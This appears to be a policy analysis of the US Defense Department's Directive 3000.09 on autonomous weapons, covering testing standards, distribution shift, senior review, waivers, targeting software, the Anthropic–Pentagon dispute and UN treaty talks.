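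Armed forces can limit the harm from undiscovered faults by introducing a system gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for airliners. Flight tests before certification may provide only about 1,000 flights, far too few to support a claim about the many millions that an aircraft type may eventually make. But they may be enough to support a claim about a small fleet's first six months, and those months then provide evidence about the next six.

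This works for airliners partly because a crash is hard to miss. A strike on the wrong vehicle may look like a success on the operator's screen, and the drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly left no video of their attacks. Suppose a unit carries out 300 strikes and reports no wrong ones. If investigators recognise only one wrong strike in ten, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong strikes rises from about 1% to about 10%.

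## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the rules for deciding when test evidence is good enough to field an American weapon that can choose its own targets. The first version, issued in November 2012, already aimed to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The directive regulates how the armed forces design, test, approve and use autonomous weapons. It does not ban them, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that news reports often claim US policy does.

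### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new version seems to have been made public by early December, so the text of 25 January 2023 is the latest that outsiders can verify, though the Pentagon may have a newer one. The law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but the Pentagon could do so without publishing the new text.

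Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that their AI is reliable and robust, two aims that may conflict. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The 2023 directive is less demanding, because tests have to show only that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". The radar networks that failed in new scenes could meet requirements that mentioned only familiar conditions, but they would hardly be robust in the memorandum's sense. The memorandum does not specify how much performance a system must keep, so its effect depends largely on how the Pentagon applies the definition.

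The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive, which CSIS notes is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to draft standard methods for testing AI, but they may never publish those methods.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how a faster process would prevent friendly fire, including from software that only recommends targets. Gallego (2026) also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to get the host country to restrict American bases. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law, so that the Pentagon could not remove them on its own.

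### Unintended engagements and unanticipated situations

The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". The term also covers harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Because the definition depends on what commanders and operators intended, it includes cases where a weapon works as programmed but hits the wrong thing.

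The directive's distinction between intended and unintended engagements is harder to apply when people attack something they have misidentified. The officers who approved the Minab strike meant to hit that building, but they apparently believed it was part of a naval base. The engagement could count as intended because they meant to hit the building, or as unintended because they meant to hit a naval base. The directive does not settle which reading is correct, but the second seems better, because under the first an attack made by mistake would count as intended whenever an officer had accepted a false label.

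The directive's definition of failure includes a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed". The "or" means that the definition covers a system that works as designed but not as its users intended, as Patriot's computer did when it applied its criteria to the Tornado in 2003. The causes of failure it lists include human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

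The armed forces must therefore guard against surprise and cannot use it as an excuse. They cannot test for a situation nobody has imagined. But the directive requires them to minimise the consequences of failures as well as their probability, and they can limit the consequences without knowing what the surprise will be. For example, a short time limit or an operator who can stop an attack reduces the harm from many different errors.

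The directive defines minimising risk as reducing it to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never attacking. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew may die if its defences do not fire. But the directive sets no figure for acceptable risk. It only makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds.

### What would count as realistic

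Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This requirement applies to every weapon the directive covers, including those that attack only targets a person has selected. The directive does not define "realistic", but the surrounding text is mostly about the enemy and repeatedly mentions countermeasures and adversary actions. The trial in which Marines hid from a detector under a cardboard box would fit that emphasis well.

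The directive covers civilians and friendly forces in less detail. Before formal development, officials must check that the design accounts for "risks to non-targets", but there may be little to test at that stage. The checklist for fielding covers these risks only indirectly, through the law of war and the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. A trial with inventive opponents but no farmers, ambulances or friendly aircraft could arguably count as realistic.

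More convincing trials would include non-targets in roughly the proportions crews will meet in the field. Testers would use real sensors in unfamiliar terrain and plant false labels without warning the crew, to see how many they accepted. If a weapon can keep attacking after it loses contact with its operator, testers would also cut the link.

Even such a trial may include too few friendly flights to reveal a rare error. Testers could partly make up for this by running recordings of thousands of ordinary flights through the software, which is much cheaper than flying them again.

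American officials defend some of the vagueness. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained that the right level differs between weapons and situations. The same could be true of "sufficient confidence". A gun that protects a ship from missiles and a drone that searches the countryside for an hour should not have to meet the same error rate. But the Pentagon could set a maximum error rate for each weapon before its trials begin, so that officials could not choose one after seeing the results.

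The directive also sets a general limit on where and when a weapon may attack, though a looser one than the Red Cross proposes. A weapon must complete its attacks within an area, a period and other constraints that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Software can check the time and its position, but it cannot detect that it has broken a constraint for which it has no input, such as a requirement that a building be empty of people.

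### Retesting when conditions change

The directive addresses distribution shift most directly in its monitoring rules. Before approving a weapon for use, officials must verify that someone is watching for "changes in operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could cause failures. Snow, a new camera or a different mission would qualify, even if the software had not changed. The service that owns the weapon must arrange more tests if the change requires them.

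Changes to the weapon itself also require testing to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The Congressional Research Service reads this as covering changes that result from machine learning. But the directive also requires proof that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, and the two requirements are hard to meet together. The Maven team retrained its models overnight on Russian tanks in Ukraine, while a full set of trials would take much longer. The directive allows "tailored" testing, so a service might rerun its old tests automatically and add new ones on images from the new region, including images of civilian vehicles.

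Monitoring may be weaker in practice. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including both weapons and other tools. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials on six had identified risks in operational use. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty. The survey concerned the Pentagon's broader AI guidelines, not Directive 3000.09. The division that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

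Other recent changes favour speed. A September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, bars services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This makes sense if officials count a new environment as a material change. A system trained over desert and then moved to a city full of delivery drones has to tell different objects apart, even though its equipment is the same.

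The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). One joint task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A task force that has to get weapons to troops quickly may find it harder to fail them in a test. The 2023 directive provides some protection, because the Pentagon's director of operational testing must approve the operational test plans for major programmes.

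### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ", but the directive does not define "substantially".

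| Weapon or software | Directive applies | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only targets an operator selected, with no autonomous mode | Yes | No |
| Supervised defence of a crewed base or ship against missiles | Yes | No |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Yes | No |
| Drone that selects its own targets on land | Yes | Yes |
| Mines | No | No |
| Targeting software that is not part of a weapon system | No | No |

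The exemption for missile defence would probably cover a system like Patriot. The reasons for it are that these weapons have a narrow task, a supervisor and very little time to respond. But the exemption depends on what a weapon is meant to attack, not on what it might hit by mistake, such as friendly aircraft. An exempt weapon must still go through testing.

Intended use also determines whether a drone counts as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A standing order or a software setting may be the only difference between such a drone and one that needs senior review. The directive forbids commanders to change the mode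 of use without approval, but they will be most tempted to do so when jamming has cut the link to the operator.

Operators may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent after a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could be up to 10 kilometres away, within an area of about 314 square kilometres. Software that recognises tanks cannot identify which ones belonged to the original group.

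Just Security finds it unclear whether the drones may keep searching and whether a broad category such as "any armored vehicle" counts as a specific target group. However, the directive states that neither a general class nor a specific type of target counts as one. Drones that attacked any tank in the area would therefore seem to be acting as autonomous weapons, even though their operators had launched them as semi-autonomous ones. A review would have to consider this beforehand, since scattering is an obvious response for tanks.

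Outsiders cannot judge how well senior review works. In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Officials later declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### Waivers

The deputy defence secretary can waive senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules, so the services would still have to test the weapon. But senior officials would no longer have to verify the results before troops received the weapon.

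The defence act for 2026 requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of each waiver. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, also applies to any later version of the directive. Each notice must describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. This makes quiet, routine waivers harder. However, troops may already be using the weapon when Congress learns of the waiver, and the law does not require the notice to list unfinished tests. Until the end of 2029, a separate law requires an annual report to Congress on approved and deployed lethal autonomous weapons.

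### Targeting software and the April 2026 doctrine

Maven probably falls outside the directive because the Pentagon does not treat it as a weapon system. If so, it is exempt from the directive's rule that a weapon's interface must show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Before the Minab strike, some officers reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, the kind of misunderstanding this rule should prevent. A House bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the extension a "big change".

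The question matters more because of a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, but it does not authorise any particular weapon. Under the directive, a weapon that a person merely supervises needs senior review unless it is exempt. But software that initiates earlier steps, such as choosing which sites to examine, could fall entirely outside these rules.

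According to NDTV, the doctrine adds that fast-moving wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that developing targets still relied less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other human work, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*.

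### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, raised the question of who decides whether AI is reliable enough for a weapon. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions". The Pentagon labelled the company a national security threat, and Michael still described it as a security risk in November.

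The reliability argument for Anthropic's limit is that language models can fail in ways that current tests do not predict, and a fully autonomous weapon has no operator to catch the error. The Pentagon's 2024 test manual excluded generative AI because procedures for testing it were not mature. A contractual limit also remains in force if the Pentagon loosens its directive, which Trump ordered it to rewrite a few months later.

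The Pentagon can reply that it already has a process for testing and approving autonomous weapons, and that it knows its missions better than a supplier does. It can also argue that soldiers cannot depend on a model that a company can switch off or alter during an operation, and that earlier test results may no longer apply to an altered model. The June memorandum orders agencies to prevent companies from doing this, through contracts or other means. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) links the memorandum to the dispute with Anthropic.

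The Pentagon has a strong argument against letting a supplier change a weapon already in service, but a weaker one against a limit that both sides know about before delivery. Its argument also does not show that any language model is ready to control a weapon. Anthropic's reliability argument supports a refusal only until adequate tests exist and a model passes them. Anyone who still objects after that needs a different argument, such as a moral objection to letting software decide whom to kill.

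### Legal reviews and the United Nations talks

When states study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

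An Article 36 review covers whether a weapon is lawful, while the directive also covers whether it works. The two questions overlap for a weapon that selects its own targets, because a lawyer needs test results to judge whether it will avoid hitting ambulances. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" in Article 36 allows a reviewer to approve a weapon for use at sea but not in a town. Article 36 does not prescribe tests or mention software updates. The directive is more detailed and requires legal reviews of modified weapons, but the Pentagon can rewrite it, whereas the Protocol binds the states that have joined it. Hegseth's counter-drone memo also sets a ten-day target for legal reviews once lawyers have the required information, which leaves them little time to request more tests.

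States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and in a formal expert group since 2017. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* set 2026 as the goal for a binding treaty. The talks will miss that goal because the expert group now has two more years. Just Security attributes much of the slow progress to disagreement over definitions. The expert group agreed on a definition in 2026, which weakens that explanation. The main dispute now seems to be whether any rules should be binding.

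The United States does not support a ban. It argued in 2018 that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. This may be true of a weapon that works in the conditions where soldiers use it, and the directive requires confidence that weapons will "function as anticipated" in such conditions. But the United States helped remove a similar requirement from the draft UN text, perhaps because it can change or waive its own requirement.
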